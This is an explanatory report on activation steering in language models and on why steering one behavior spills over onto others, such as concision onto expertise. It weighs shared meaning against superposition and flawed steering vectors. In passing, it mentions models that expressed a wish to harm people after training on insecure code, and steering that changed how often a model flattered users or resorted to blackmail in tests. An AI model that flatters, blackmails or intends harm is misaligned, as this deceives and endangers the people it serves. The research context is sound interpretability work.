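# Why steering one behavior of a language model changes others: real correlation between concepts or artifact of representation

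## Steering vectors, spillover and the possible causes

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. An engineer finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that goes with some behavior, such as refusing requests or answering briefly, and adds a multiple of that direction every time the model processes a piece of text. Other behaviors usually change too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about fifty behaviors in each of three open models and found side effects in a third to a half of the behavior pairs they tested.

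There are two competing kinds of explanation for why steering one behavior changes another. The behaviors may be related in what the words mean, in the world, or in the model's training text, in which case a model that changed one without the other would be wrong. Or the connection may be an artifact of how the model represents concepts and how people build steering vectors, in which case a better representation or a better vector would remove it. A developer who wants to reduce flattery without affecting refusal needs to know which explanation applies.

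### Activations, directions and vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers updates in sequence. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model often used in steering research, the list has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in, so the stream after any layer is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers have added so far. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as a memory that all the layers share. This additive design makes steering easy, because a vector that an engineer adds from outside becomes input to every later layer, just like the model's own contributions.

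A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving the activations along it strengthens the concept in the output, and their position along it measures how strongly the concept is present. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, from a strong version, that all or nearly all do, and considers the strong version almost certainly false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, similarly treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Steering needs only the weak version, provided that the concepts it covers include the behaviors being steered.

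The usual recipe for finding the direction is the difference of means. It starts from a contrast set, a collection of paired examples with and without the behavior. Braun's example is short-sightedness about rewards. A question offers ten dollars now or a hundred in a week; one copy of the text ends with the impatient answer filled in, the other with the patient one. Braun ran 250 such pairs through Llama 2-7B-Chat, recorded the activations at the answer in layer 13, and averaged each side. For a behavior A the steering vector is

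v_A = (mean activation with A) − (mean activation without A)

and steering replaces the activation h at the chosen layer by

h′ = h + α v_A

where α is the strength. A negative α lowers the behavior. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sides of the contrast set have in common. It keeps everything in which they differ on average, and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that the behavior is the only such thing.

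A steering vector changes a model's activations, while a probe only reads them. The probe is a simple classifier or regression that turns an activation h into a score for some behavior B. A linear probe does this with the dot product r_B · h, which multiplies the activation entry by entry with a direction r_B and adds up the products. A probe that predicts B well shows that the activations contain information about B but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. The direction that best reads a behavior can therefore differ from the one that best produces it. Ong and colleagues deliberately use a steering vector for the behavior they push and a separate probe for each behavior they watch, so they can make forecasts even for behaviors that none of their vectors reliably moved.

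Researchers mostly compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite.

### Concise answers that seem less expert

*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve style words that developers often put into prompts, including "concise", "expert" and "friendly". Three models answered the same opening messages with and without each word, and a judge model compared every styled answer with a neutral one. Although experts can be brief, prompts that asked only for conciseness produced answers that won the comparison on expertise just 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

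Those numbers come from prompting. In a follow-up, Cho and colleagues kept the request for conciseness in the prompt and added a steering vector for expertise to Llama 3, to restore the expertise that the request had reduced. The share of comparisons won on expertise rose from 28% to 66%, but the share won on conciseness fell from 81% to 37%. The trade-off thus also appeared under steering, in the opposite direction.

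This report calls the steered behavior the source and any behavior whose change is measured a target. In that follow-up, expertise was the source and conciseness was a target. Spillover is the measured change in a target behavior when a source behavior is steered. Entanglement is a systematic dependence between two behaviors, and spillover is a sign of it. A single spillover doesn't establish entanglement, because it may be noise or the effect of steering so strongly that it disturbs everything.

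The spillover from one behavior to another can differ from the spillover in reverse. In the prompting data of Cho and colleagues, asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient (they won 66.0% of comparisons), while asking for efficiency made them seem less expert (they won 34.6%). An explanation of entanglement has to allow for this asymmetry.

### The first-order account

Suppose an engineer adds α v_A at one layer and a probe r_B reads behavior B a few layers later. The layers in between compute some complicated function F of the activation, so B's score is r_B · F(h) without steering and r_B · F(h + α v_A) with it. For a small push, any smooth function is nearly straight:

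F(h + α v_A) ≈ F(h) + α J v_A

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give how much each number in the later activation changes per unit of change in each number of the earlier one. Subtracting the unsteered score leaves

change in B ≈ α × r_B · (J v_A)

Spillover onto B is the steering strength multiplied by the match between the direction used to read out B and the steering vector after the later layers have transformed it.

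Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, derives the same expression for features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ong and colleagues use the expression to forecast spillover. They replace J with a matrix W, which they fit by regression to predict later activations from earlier ones on ordinary, unsteered text, and compute r_B · (W v_A) for each pair. This substitution is practical, but the regression can pick up what tends to occur together in that text as well as how the layers transform an added steering vector.

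This account is limited because J depends on the activation at which it is computed, and so on the prompt and the position in it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the linear picture holds only near that activation. *Verbalizable Representations* gets a general-purpose J by averaging over a thousand prompts, which smooths away what is specific to each one. The push also doesn't stay small in practice. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the terms that the formula drops grow with the square of the push, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples them. Measured behavior is still fairly close to linear at moderate strengths. Ong and colleagues tested whether scores followed a straight line as steering strength increased, and the test rejected linearity for 12 to 23% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with the 5% expected by chance.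 The linear approximation is therefore good enough for sorting causes, but not for predicting exact amounts.

Here is an example with vectors of two numbers instead of 4,096. The strength is 1 and v_A = (1, 0). In the first case, the later layers pass everything on unchanged, so J is the identity matrix, and the probe for B is r_B = (0.3, 0.954), which has length 1. Steering A then changes B by 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.954 = 0.3, which is also the cosine similarity of the two directions. Steering B along r_B and reading A along v_A gives 0.3 again, because the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order.

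Now let r_B = (0, 1), orthogonal to v_A, and let J = [[1, 0], [0.4, 1]], written row by row. The later layers then add 0.4 times the first number to the second. The steering vector (1, 0) arrives at the probe as (1, 0.4), so B goes up by 0.4. A push along B's direction, (0, 1), arrives unchanged and does not affect A. The cosine similarity between v_A and r_B is zero, so an engineer who checked only that would expect no spillover in either direction.

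### Four places where spillover can start

The simplest possibility is that B partly means the same as A. If giving detail is part of what people mean by expertise, then an accurate measure of expertise has to take length into account, and r_B should have a component along the direction for conciseness. The data of Cho and colleagues fit this reading, since answers to the "expert" prompt were typically longer than the neutral ones in more than 70% of comparisons. When the measure is a judge reading finished text, the dependence need not involve the model's internals at all, because a short answer offers less evidence of expertise whoever wrote it.

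In learned inference, A and B mean different things, but A was good evidence for B in the training text, and the later layers have learned to compute B partly from A. If curt replies in that text came mostly from people who knew little about the question, steering toward curtness could also lower expertise in the later layers. This link would be the 0.4 in J. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) planted a connection of this general kind by training models on documents about Ducky, a fictitious character who explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Afterwards, bringing out the duck manner alone, through either steering or further training, also brought out the advice about friends. Such a learned link is called a behavioral coupling. It may not be in the later layers, however. A steering vector computed from the duck manner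 might already contain the rest of the character, in which case the link would be in v_A before the later layers processed it.

Spillover can also come from overlapping storage. Two unrelated concepts can have directions that are not orthogonal, because a model may store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that some overlap is then unavoidable even between logically independent concepts. Interference is the contribution that one stored concept makes to the readout of another through this overlap. In the two-number example, J is the identity and the spillover is 0.3 whether the overlap comes from shared meaning or from superposition. Inspecting v_A and r_B cannot separate the two cases, because they differ in why the directions overlap.

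The last possible cause is an impure vector, one that contains something besides A. Suppose the brief answers in a contrast set also use plainer vocabulary. The difference of means will then contain both brevity and plainness, and the plainer vocabulary may be what makes the model sound less expert. For example, if J is the identity, r_B = (0, 1) and the true direction for A is (1, 0), but the contrast set yields (1, 0.4), then B rises by 0.4. This is the same increase as under learned inference, but here it comes from the vector rather than the model.

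Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) raised this concern in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, a study of gambling tasks. They derived one vector from an instruction to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, so it might push the model toward large numbers without changing its general willingness to take risks. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had blamed spurious correlations for some cases where steering moved a behavior in the wrong direction.

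Since the formula is linear, contributions from several causes add up. They can also cancel, so a spillover near zero does not prove that two behaviors are independent.

### Origin and removability

Where a dependence comes from and whether anyone can remove it are separate questions, and Braun contrasts two examples that help to distinguish them. In word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed vector, gender and profession are entangled. Subtracting "man" from the vector for "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "nurse". Braun calls such correlations spurious. However, some entanglement between sentiment and toxicity might be inherent, because toxic text usually has negative sentiment.

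A spurious correlation is different from a representational artifact. Gender and profession are correlated in text, and to a degree in the world, because some jobs have in fact had few women in them. This is a concept correlation, a dependence between concepts that exists outside the model. A careful engineer would still want to remove it, and the meanings of the words allow that, since "female doctor" is no contradiction. Calling the link "spurious" is a judgment about what it is good for. A representational artifact is a dependence that comes from how a model stores concepts, and another model of the same data could lack it. Interference from crowded storage is an artifact in this sense, but it may be hard to remove, because moving one direction away from another in a full space can make it overlap with a third concept.

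Even an "inherent" correlation between concepts can be imperfect, and Braun qualifies this one with "usually". A cheerful insult is toxic without sounding negative, and a letter of condolence is sad without being toxic. Toxicity and negativity can therefore occur separately in single texts, though they stay correlated over a large collection.

In the example with J = [[1, 0], [0.4, 1]], replacing the steering vector (1, 0) with (1, −0.4) removes the spillover. The new vector becomes (1, 0) at the later layer, so A rises by 1 and B does not change. The inference from A to B, which comes from training text, is still in the model; the new vector only compensates for it. Choosing this vector requires knowing J. Engineers can make the steering vector orthogonal to r_B without knowing J, but this changes nothing here because the two are already orthogonal.

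In the other example, with an overlap of 0.3, removing from v_A its component along r_B brings the spillover to zero and weakens the effect on A from 1 to 0.91. In general, an overlap of c leaves 1 − c² of the effect. At an overlap of 0.9 that is 0.19, so the engineer must push about five times as hard to get the same change in A, which takes the model outside the range where the first-order account is reliable. The calculation is the same whether shared meaning or crowded storage produced the overlap, but the resulting vector is different. If the overlap was interference, the altered vector is still a vector for A, whereas if it was shared meaning, the removal also takes away part of A. The model may then produce an odd kind of conciseness that lacks whatever made brevity seem inexpert.

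### Tests that separate the causes

Measuring spillover once cannot identify its cause, as the repeated 0.4 above makes plain. Several kinds of experiment can narrow it down.

Kocielnik and colleagues use two interventions. The first subtracts the directions for B from the steering vector before adding it. The second subtracts the same directions from the activations at every layer and every token while the model runs. Editing the vector removes whatever part of B is already in it, whether that comes from shared meaning, overlapping storage or a careless contrast set. Editing the activations also removes what later layers add. If spillover survives the first intervention but disappears under the second, it must therefore arise in those later layers, as the learned inference explanation predicts. However, the second intervention may also remove something the model needs to answer at all, in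 which case a drop in spillover would say little about its cause.

To test for impure vectors, the same researchers use shortcut controls. They build separate directions for things the steering vector may also encode, such as the wording of the task or a preference for larger quantities, then subtract these from the vector and see how much of the effect is left. They also inject random directions of matched strength to measure how much change any injection of that size would cause. A related check is to rebuild the vector for A from a differently composed contrast set. If the spillover comes from an accident of the original examples, it should change when the examples do.

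One test of the overlap account is to steer A and measure B, then steer B and measure A. As Ong and colleagues point out, any similarity measure gives the same value whichever behavior comes first, so it cannot predict that steering A raises B while steering B lowers A. Asymmetric spillover is therefore evidence that overlap between steering vectors is not the full explanation. It does not by itself establish learned inference, because a behavior's probe and its steering vector can point in different directions, which is enough to produce asymmetry. For a more direct test, Ong and colleagues predict spillover from r_B · v_A and then from r_B · (W v_A). Any gain in accuracy from including W is evidence that the intervening layers matter.

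None of this distinguishes shared meaning from crowded storage, because the two look alike inside a single model. If two behaviors really go together, they should also vary together in text the model produces without steering, and the pattern should recur in other models trained on similar data. Interference from crowded storage need not produce either result. For example, a second model trained on the same data from a different random start could place the directions differently. Even a recurring pattern could come from either shared meaning or mere regularities in the training text.

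Hahm and colleagues can address that remaining doubt because they set the correlation themselves. One of their invented characters likes owls and acacia trees, two tastes that are unrelated in meaning. They train one copy of a model on documents about the character and leave another copy without that training. They then elicit a love of owls in both copies and ask each about trees. Any difference between the copies' answers can only come from the documents.

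## The case that entanglement reflects real relations between concepts

People who hear that a new colleague is warm tend to expect the colleague to be agreeable too. Language models learn from text by writers who share such expectations, and learning which traits go together helps the models predict that text. On this view, steering a model toward warmth should also make it more agreeable, and if it didn't, the model would have failed to learn how these traits are related in people.

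Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, suggest that overlap between directions may be a "feature" rather than a "bug". They attribute it to correlations between the concepts in language and thought. Earlier work on steering had mostly attributed side effects to random superposition. Their argument goes back to Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who wrote in 1986 that networks generalize because related concepts share parts of their representation. A network that learns something new about dogs has partly learned it about wolves too. Making the two representations orthogonal would remove both the interference and the generalization.

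### Dependence by meaning and dependence by statistics

Some concepts constrain each other by definition. A concise answer uses few words and a thorough one covers everything relevant, so once an answer has no padding, covering more takes more words. This is true whatever text a model learned from, and no steering vector can change it. But the tradeoff applies only when little padding is left, so a rambling answer can become both more concise and more thorough.

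Warmth and agreeableness are related more loosely. A nurse can be warm and still firmly refuse a patient's request for more morphine. The traits go together on average, but someone who knows the nurse well has little reason to rely on the average. Spillover that comes from a statistical dependence should therefore shrink when the context gives direct evidence about the second trait, while spillover that comes from a dependence by meaning should persist in any context. For example, if a prompt already describes a character as warm but blunt, steering for warmth should hardly change the bluntness.

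### The argument from rational inference

Elementary probability makes the statistical version precise. Let P(A) be the probability a model gives to the speaker being warm, and P(B) the probability it gives to the speaker being agreeable. Then

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × (1 − P(A))

where P(B | A) is the probability that a warm speaker is agreeable. If steering changes P(A) and leaves the conditional probabilities alone, then

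change in P(B) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × change in P(A)

Suppose a model estimates that 70% of warm speakers are agreeable and 40% of other speakers are. Raising the probability that a speaker is warm from 50% to 90% then raises the probability that the speaker is agreeable from 55% to 67%. A model that left the second probability at 55% would be inconsistent with its own estimates.

There is some evidence that steering does act on a quantity like P(A). Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1-8B whether it would say various things, for example statements typical of a narcissist. They varied the steering strength α and the number N of example answers in the prompt. In their account the examples are evidence, while steering changes the prior, the probability that the model starts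 from:

log odds of A = aα + b + γN^κ

The constants a, b, γ and κ come from fitting the data, and κ is below 1 because each further example counts for less. For steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.)

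This supports only half of the argument. Bigelow and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that the directions for different concepts are nearly orthogonal and dropping the terms for spillover from one concept to another. Each experiment also covered only a single concept and its absence, so the step from A to B remains an extrapolation.

The two-concept argument also predicts that when A and B trade places, the difference in square brackets can change in size but not in sign, because in both cases it has the sign of the correlation between them. The prompting data of Cho and colleagues contradict this, since the effect of expertise on efficiency and the effect of efficiency on expertise had opposite signs. Inference could still account for this result if a third concept is involved, such as brevity, which a request for efficiency brings in and a request for expertise may not. But unless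 the explanation specifies that concept in advance, it will fit any result.

A deeper difficulty is that warmth produced by steering is not evidence of agreeableness, because the developer chose it. Similarly, someone who sees a barometer fall expects rain, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand does not. Defenders of the inference view can reply that the later layers receive only the altered activations, which resemble those of a model that has just read about a warm speaker, so they respond in the same way. This plausibly explains why spillover happens, but it makes the spillover correct only if the developer wanted the model to act like a typical warm person.

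The best examples of such inferences about conduct, as opposed to traits, come from training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that training an assistant to produce an output makes it more like the sort of character who would produce it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code that nobody requested also express a wish to harm people, since a programmer who plants vulnerabilities is more likely than others to be malicious. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because the code is then evidence only of following instructions. An inference should depend on context in this way, but a fixed overlap between "insecure code" and "malice" would not obviously do so. Steering, however, adds the same vector in every context, so it may not provide the cues that prevented the inference here.

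### The semantic differential

The idea that concepts vary along a few broad dimensions is much older than language models. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft and hard or ugly and beautiful. Ratings on dozens of scales varied mostly along three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). According to Kozlowski and colleagues, the same three appeared in many countries and cultures. Psychologists of emotion identified three similar dimensions, which *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) presents alongside Osgood's: valence (how pleasant something is), arousal (how excited or calm) and dominance (how much in control).

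The finding suggests that people associate almost every everyday quality with others. Anyone who knows that a word is pleasant, weak and calm can guess fairly well where it falls on the soft–hard scale. If language models have learned these associations, steering a word along one scale should also move it along others, by amounts that can be predicted from the human ratings.

### Thirty-two axes inside language models

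Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested that prediction in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. Their human data come from a recent repeat of a 1958 survey. In the repeat, 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words on scales between opposites. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, leaving 32.

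They then built the same table from the activations of two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each word, they ran four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations at layer 8 in the small model and layer 40 in the large one. For each scale, they took the difference of means over ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and terrible, and called the resulting direction a semantic axis. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

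A word's position along an axis correlated with people's ratings of it, from just above 0.3 on the weakest scales to more than 0.8 on the strongest. The angles between axes matter more for spillover, and they also matched the survey. When people's ratings on two scales were positively correlated, the two axes had a high cosine similarity. Kozlowski and colleagues had earlier measured this relationship in Gemma 3 12B, using 28 axes in the embedding matrix, the table of fixed vectors with which a model first encodes its tokens. The cosine similarities between those axes correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations.

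Kozlowski and Boutyline used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that capture the most variation in a set of vectors, to measure how much the 32 axes share. If the axes were all orthogonal, each component would capture 1/32 of the variation, or 3.1%, and three would capture 9.4%. Instead, the first three captured more than 45% in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. Together, they spanned nearly the same space as the survey's three main dimensions, although only evaluation closely matched its human counterpart one to one.

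The steering experiment asked the model questions such as whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or with "hard". While the model processed the question, the researchers added a vector for another axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the activations at the word "piano". The vector was a third as long as those activations. The researchers added nothing at the position where the model answers, so the vector could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented the piano. Across all pairs of axes, spillover was proportional to the cosine similarity between the steered axis and the measured one, and it had the same sign.

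Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but steering also moved the intended axis about ten times less than in the smaller model. The drop in spillover is therefore weak evidence that larger models keep their concepts further apart. For example, if steering moved the intended rating by 20 percentage points and a neighboring one by 8 in a small model, and by 2 and 0.8 points in a large one, the spillover would be ten times smaller but still 40% of the intended effect. Raising the strength until steering worked in the large model would bring the side effect back. The smaller share of variation on three components is a better hint of separation in the 70B model, though even that comparison is uncertain because the researchers took the activations from different relative depths in the two models.

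The scale of measurement can similarly mislead. In the smallest Qwen model, many spillovers seemed near zero because the model already gave its answer almost all the probability, so even doubling a small probability added only a percentage point or two. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the same effects in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, the cluster near zero disappeared.

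This experiment shows that the angles between axes match human associations and predict spillover. But because it used the same axes to predict spillover and to steer, it can't rule out that something besides meaning contributed to those angles. For example, the ten opposites for soft–hard may also differ in pleasantness.

### Beliefs about a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) based their prediction on how a model behaves without steering. They gave Llama 3.1-8B short synthetic stories and asked it after each sentence how strongly an emotion applied to the story so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and treated the result as the model's degree of belief. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating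 drops when he falls and recovers after the rescue. The researchers tracked six emotions this way, as well as six genres and six arbitrary concepts with no common theme.

They also recorded the activations while the model read the stories without a question. Linear probes on these activations predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 for emotions and genres, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the activations contained this information even when the model wasn't asked for it.

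Next the researchers reduced the ratings and the activations to separate maps with few dimensions. In each map, they placed every concept at the average position of the passages that expressed it most strongly. Concepts that were close together in one map tended to be close together in the other, with distances correlating at 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for genres. For emotions, distances in the ratings map also correlated at 0.93 with distances computed from human ratings of valence and arousal.

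The effects of steering followed the map of ratings. A vector for sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Over all pairs, closeness in the map correlated with the effect of steering at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. Squaring these correlations shows that the map accounts for about 42% of the variation in steering effects for emotions and 18% for genres. Relations between concepts thus predict the direction of spillover much better than chance, but leave most of the variation unexplained.

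The arbitrary concepts served as a control. Their distances in the two maps still correlated at 0.71, so ratings and activations can match fairly well even when concepts share no theme. But the map no longer predicted how steering one concept affected the others. If this procedure produced predictive maps for any set of concepts, it should have worked here too. Its failure suggests that the predictions for emotions and genres depend on how those concepts are related. With only six concepts in a set, though, chance could hide a link as weak as the one for genres. The arbitrary concepts were also not entirely unrelated, since they included both animals and magic, and Bigelow and colleagues note that the animals in these stories often talk.

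The control that supports this view also gives a reason to doubt it. Steering the arbitrary concepts changed the intended concept less, and the other concepts more, than steering emotions or genres did. If relations between concepts were the main cause of spillover, the arbitrary concepts should have shown the least, because they are the least related. Something else must cause much of the spillover among them, and it could also cause spillover among emotions and genres.

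For the same concepts in the same model, difference-of-means vectors caused less spillover than vectors taken from the probes. They also had a smaller maximum effect on the intended concept, so, as with the 70B model, part of the apparent gain in precision may be due to weaker steering.

### From word ratings to refusal

A developer could reasonably doubt that Osgood's dimensions apply at all to behaviors like refusing a request or flattering a user. A model does these things over a whole answer, usually after training that rewarded or discouraged them, whereas rating a piano as soft or a story as sad is a judgment about something in the text.

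Some evidence links human-like relations between concepts to the effects of steering. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories in which characters feel those emotions. The two main dimensions of these vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81) and arousal (0.66), and steering with the vectors changed how often the model flattered users or resorted to blackmail in tests. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found that steering along emotional axes that match human word ratings shifts refusal and sycophancy. But they attribute this to word probabilities, since words typical of refusal, such as "sorry", differ in emotional tone from words typical of compliance, such as "sure".

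If that explanation is right, an emotional vector can change refusal just by making certain opening words more likely, without any inference that calm people refuse more often. The dependence would still come from real associations, but with the word "sorry" rather than with refusing. An engineer might then weaken the dependence by training the model to decline in different words, which would not affect a relation between the behaviors themselves.

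### Agreement with people and agreement with the world

All the human data above record what people associate, and those associations are sometimes wrong. In *Blinded by Beauty*, Talamas, Mavor and Perrett (2016) had people rate the faces of 100 university students whose academic results the researchers knew. Raters expected the attractive students to be more intelligent, more conscientious and better at their studies, but attractiveness did not correlate with the students' actual academic performance.

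The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression of a person to influence judgments of their particular qualities. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interviews, says that this effect can inflate the correlations among ratings, but stresses that some of the halo is valid. Attractive people are somewhat more likely to have several of the good qualities that others see in them, though the difference is much smaller than the agreement among raters suggests.

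Evaluation, the largest of Osgood's dimensions, is what a general halo effect would look like in survey data. A model that reproduced people's ratings perfectly would also reproduce their halo effects and stereotypes, and this would not lower the correlation of 0.76 between axes and survey. Such links are still correlations between concepts, but the claim that a model ought to keep them is less convincing. A hiring assistant that rates a candidate's reasoning higher after being steered toward "beautiful" has accurately learned how people judge, but its rating is a poor measure of the candidate's reasoning.

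### Whether the geometry was avoidable

Even if the overlaps mirror human associations, a model might have been able to do without them. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model with thousands of dimensions had ample room to keep 28 everyday scales apart, so lack of space did not force those scales to overlap. The model could also have stored them at right angles and left the inferences between them to later layers, and steering one scale would have produced the same spillover.

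Kozlowski and colleagues tried to remove the overlap between axes by whitening the embedding space, which rescales it so that no direction varies more than any other and shared variation disappears. Afterwards, the correlation between word positions and human ratings was about 20% lower on average. This drop supports their conclusion that the overlap carries meaning, but most of the correlation remained, so most of what an axis captures about human ratings did not depend on the overlap that whitening removed.

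The overlaps were modest. Many pairs of axes in the embedding matrix had cosine similarities below 0.05, and a large share of the rest were between 0.1 and 0.3. As in the earlier two-number example, removing overlaps of this size would barely weaken a steering vector. Only steering experiments can show whether removing the overlap also removes the spillover, as researchers have tried to do with the Big Five personality traits.

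Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Claude models all learned from large collections of human writing, so their similar geometry doesn't prove that this geometry was unavoidable. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the emotional structure in Claude, and expected that even a simple embedding model might have it.

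## The case that entanglement comes from crowded storage

The 28 scales that Kozlowski and colleagues examined fit easily into a few thousand dimensions. But a language model also has to store people, places, languages, programming idioms and much else. If these amount to hundreds of thousands of concepts, most of them can't have a dimension to themselves. The directions for two unrelated concepts, such as brevity and Portugal, may then overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. On this view, spillover is a kind of noise, and steering one behavior can change another that is unrelated to it.

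### More concepts than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) tested the idea on very small networks. Each network received a list of made-up features, compressed it into a shorter list and was trained to reconstruct the original. One experiment used five features and two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the network stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

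To restore a feature, the network takes the dot product of the feature's direction with the compressed activation, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Networks without this last operation, the ReLU, never stored more features than they had dimensions.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explains the role of the ReLU with three features in a plane. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, so all three values are correct. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Storing the extra feature causes errors on such inputs,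 but the trade-off is worthwhile when features are sparse because they are rarely active together. If two features are each independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only one input in 10,000.

The ReLU removes only negative interference. To remove small positive interference, the network can learn to add a negative constant before the ReLU, which pushes weak signals below zero. This also shrinks genuine signals.

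Shi and colleagues write the readout of a concept in a form that makes the interference explicit. Let f_j be how active concept j is and w_j the direction that stores it. In this report's notation, the readout of B is then

r_B · h = (r_B · w_B) f_B + Σ (r_B · w_j) f_j + r_B · ξ

where the sum runs over every concept j other than B. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The last term covers whatever else is in the activation. An overlap r_B · w_j matters only to the extent that concept j is active, and for this reason *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that angles alone are an incomplete measure of interference. Two concepts with overlapping directions hardly disturb each other if they are seldom active together.

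### Why steering would expose the overlap

Steering toward A raises f_A by α, so the readout of B changes by α (r_B · w_A). In ordinary text, A is inactive most of the time, so the overlap does little harm. But a steering vector makes A active at every token, often more strongly than any text would.

Steering can also overwhelm the filter. Suppose r_B · w_A is 0.05 and the filter removes the first 0.1 of any signal for B. When a text activates A with a strength of 1, the interference is 0.05 and B does not react. Steering A with a strength of 8 produces interference of 0.4, of which 0.3 gets past the filter. Steering A could therefore activate B even in a model that keeps the two concepts separate in normal use.

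Elhage and colleagues saw a related effect in their toy networks, which became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes chosen to cause large errors, and the successful changes exploited overlaps between feature directions. A steering vector also introduces a change that was absent from training, though it isn't designed to cause errors.

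If filters of this kind were important for behaviors, steering should cause almost no spillover until its strength passes some threshold. Ong and colleagues mostly found that scores changed linearly with steering strength at moderate strengths. Overlap may still explain their spillover, but there is little sign that a filter suppresses it.

### Predictions about width and training runs

If crowding causes spillover, it should occur even between concepts that are unrelated in meaning and don't tend to appear together in text, and wider models should show less of it.

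Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, provide some support for the role of width. In their toy networks, the typical overlap between stored features fell in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so a network four times as wide had half the overlap. They also examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured overlap between tokens in the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for each token. The squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, as it did in the toy networks. However, tokens aren't behaviors, and extra width may not reduce interference immediately. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a toy network that is too narrow to represent every feature represents more of them as it widens, and its error starts to fall in inverse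 proportion to width only once it represents them all.

Steering experiments have not shown the expected decline in side effects in wider models. Ong and colleagues steered 52 behaviors in each of two models and found 1,124 significant side effects in Gemma-3-4B and 1,676 in the larger and wider Gemma-3-12B. This is weak evidence against crowding because the count also depends on measurement noise and on how strongly each model can be steered. Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within each model.

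If chance decides which concepts end up close together, a second training run should produce different pairs. In toy networks, though, correlations in the data strongly influence which features share space, and overlap between concepts that occur together can help the network. In real models, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that the cosine similarities among personality vectors follow much the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.90.

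A defender of the artifact view can give up the prediction about width and keep the one about training runs. Shi and colleagues describe networks in which several features shared a neuron even though there was enough room for every feature. The random starting weights favored the same neuron for all of them, and training preserved the arrangement. This kind of sharing would not disappear in a wider model. But features can share neurons without having overlapping directions. If two directions at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, both involve the same two neurons, but they stay at right angles and don't interfere.

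### How much overlap chance produces

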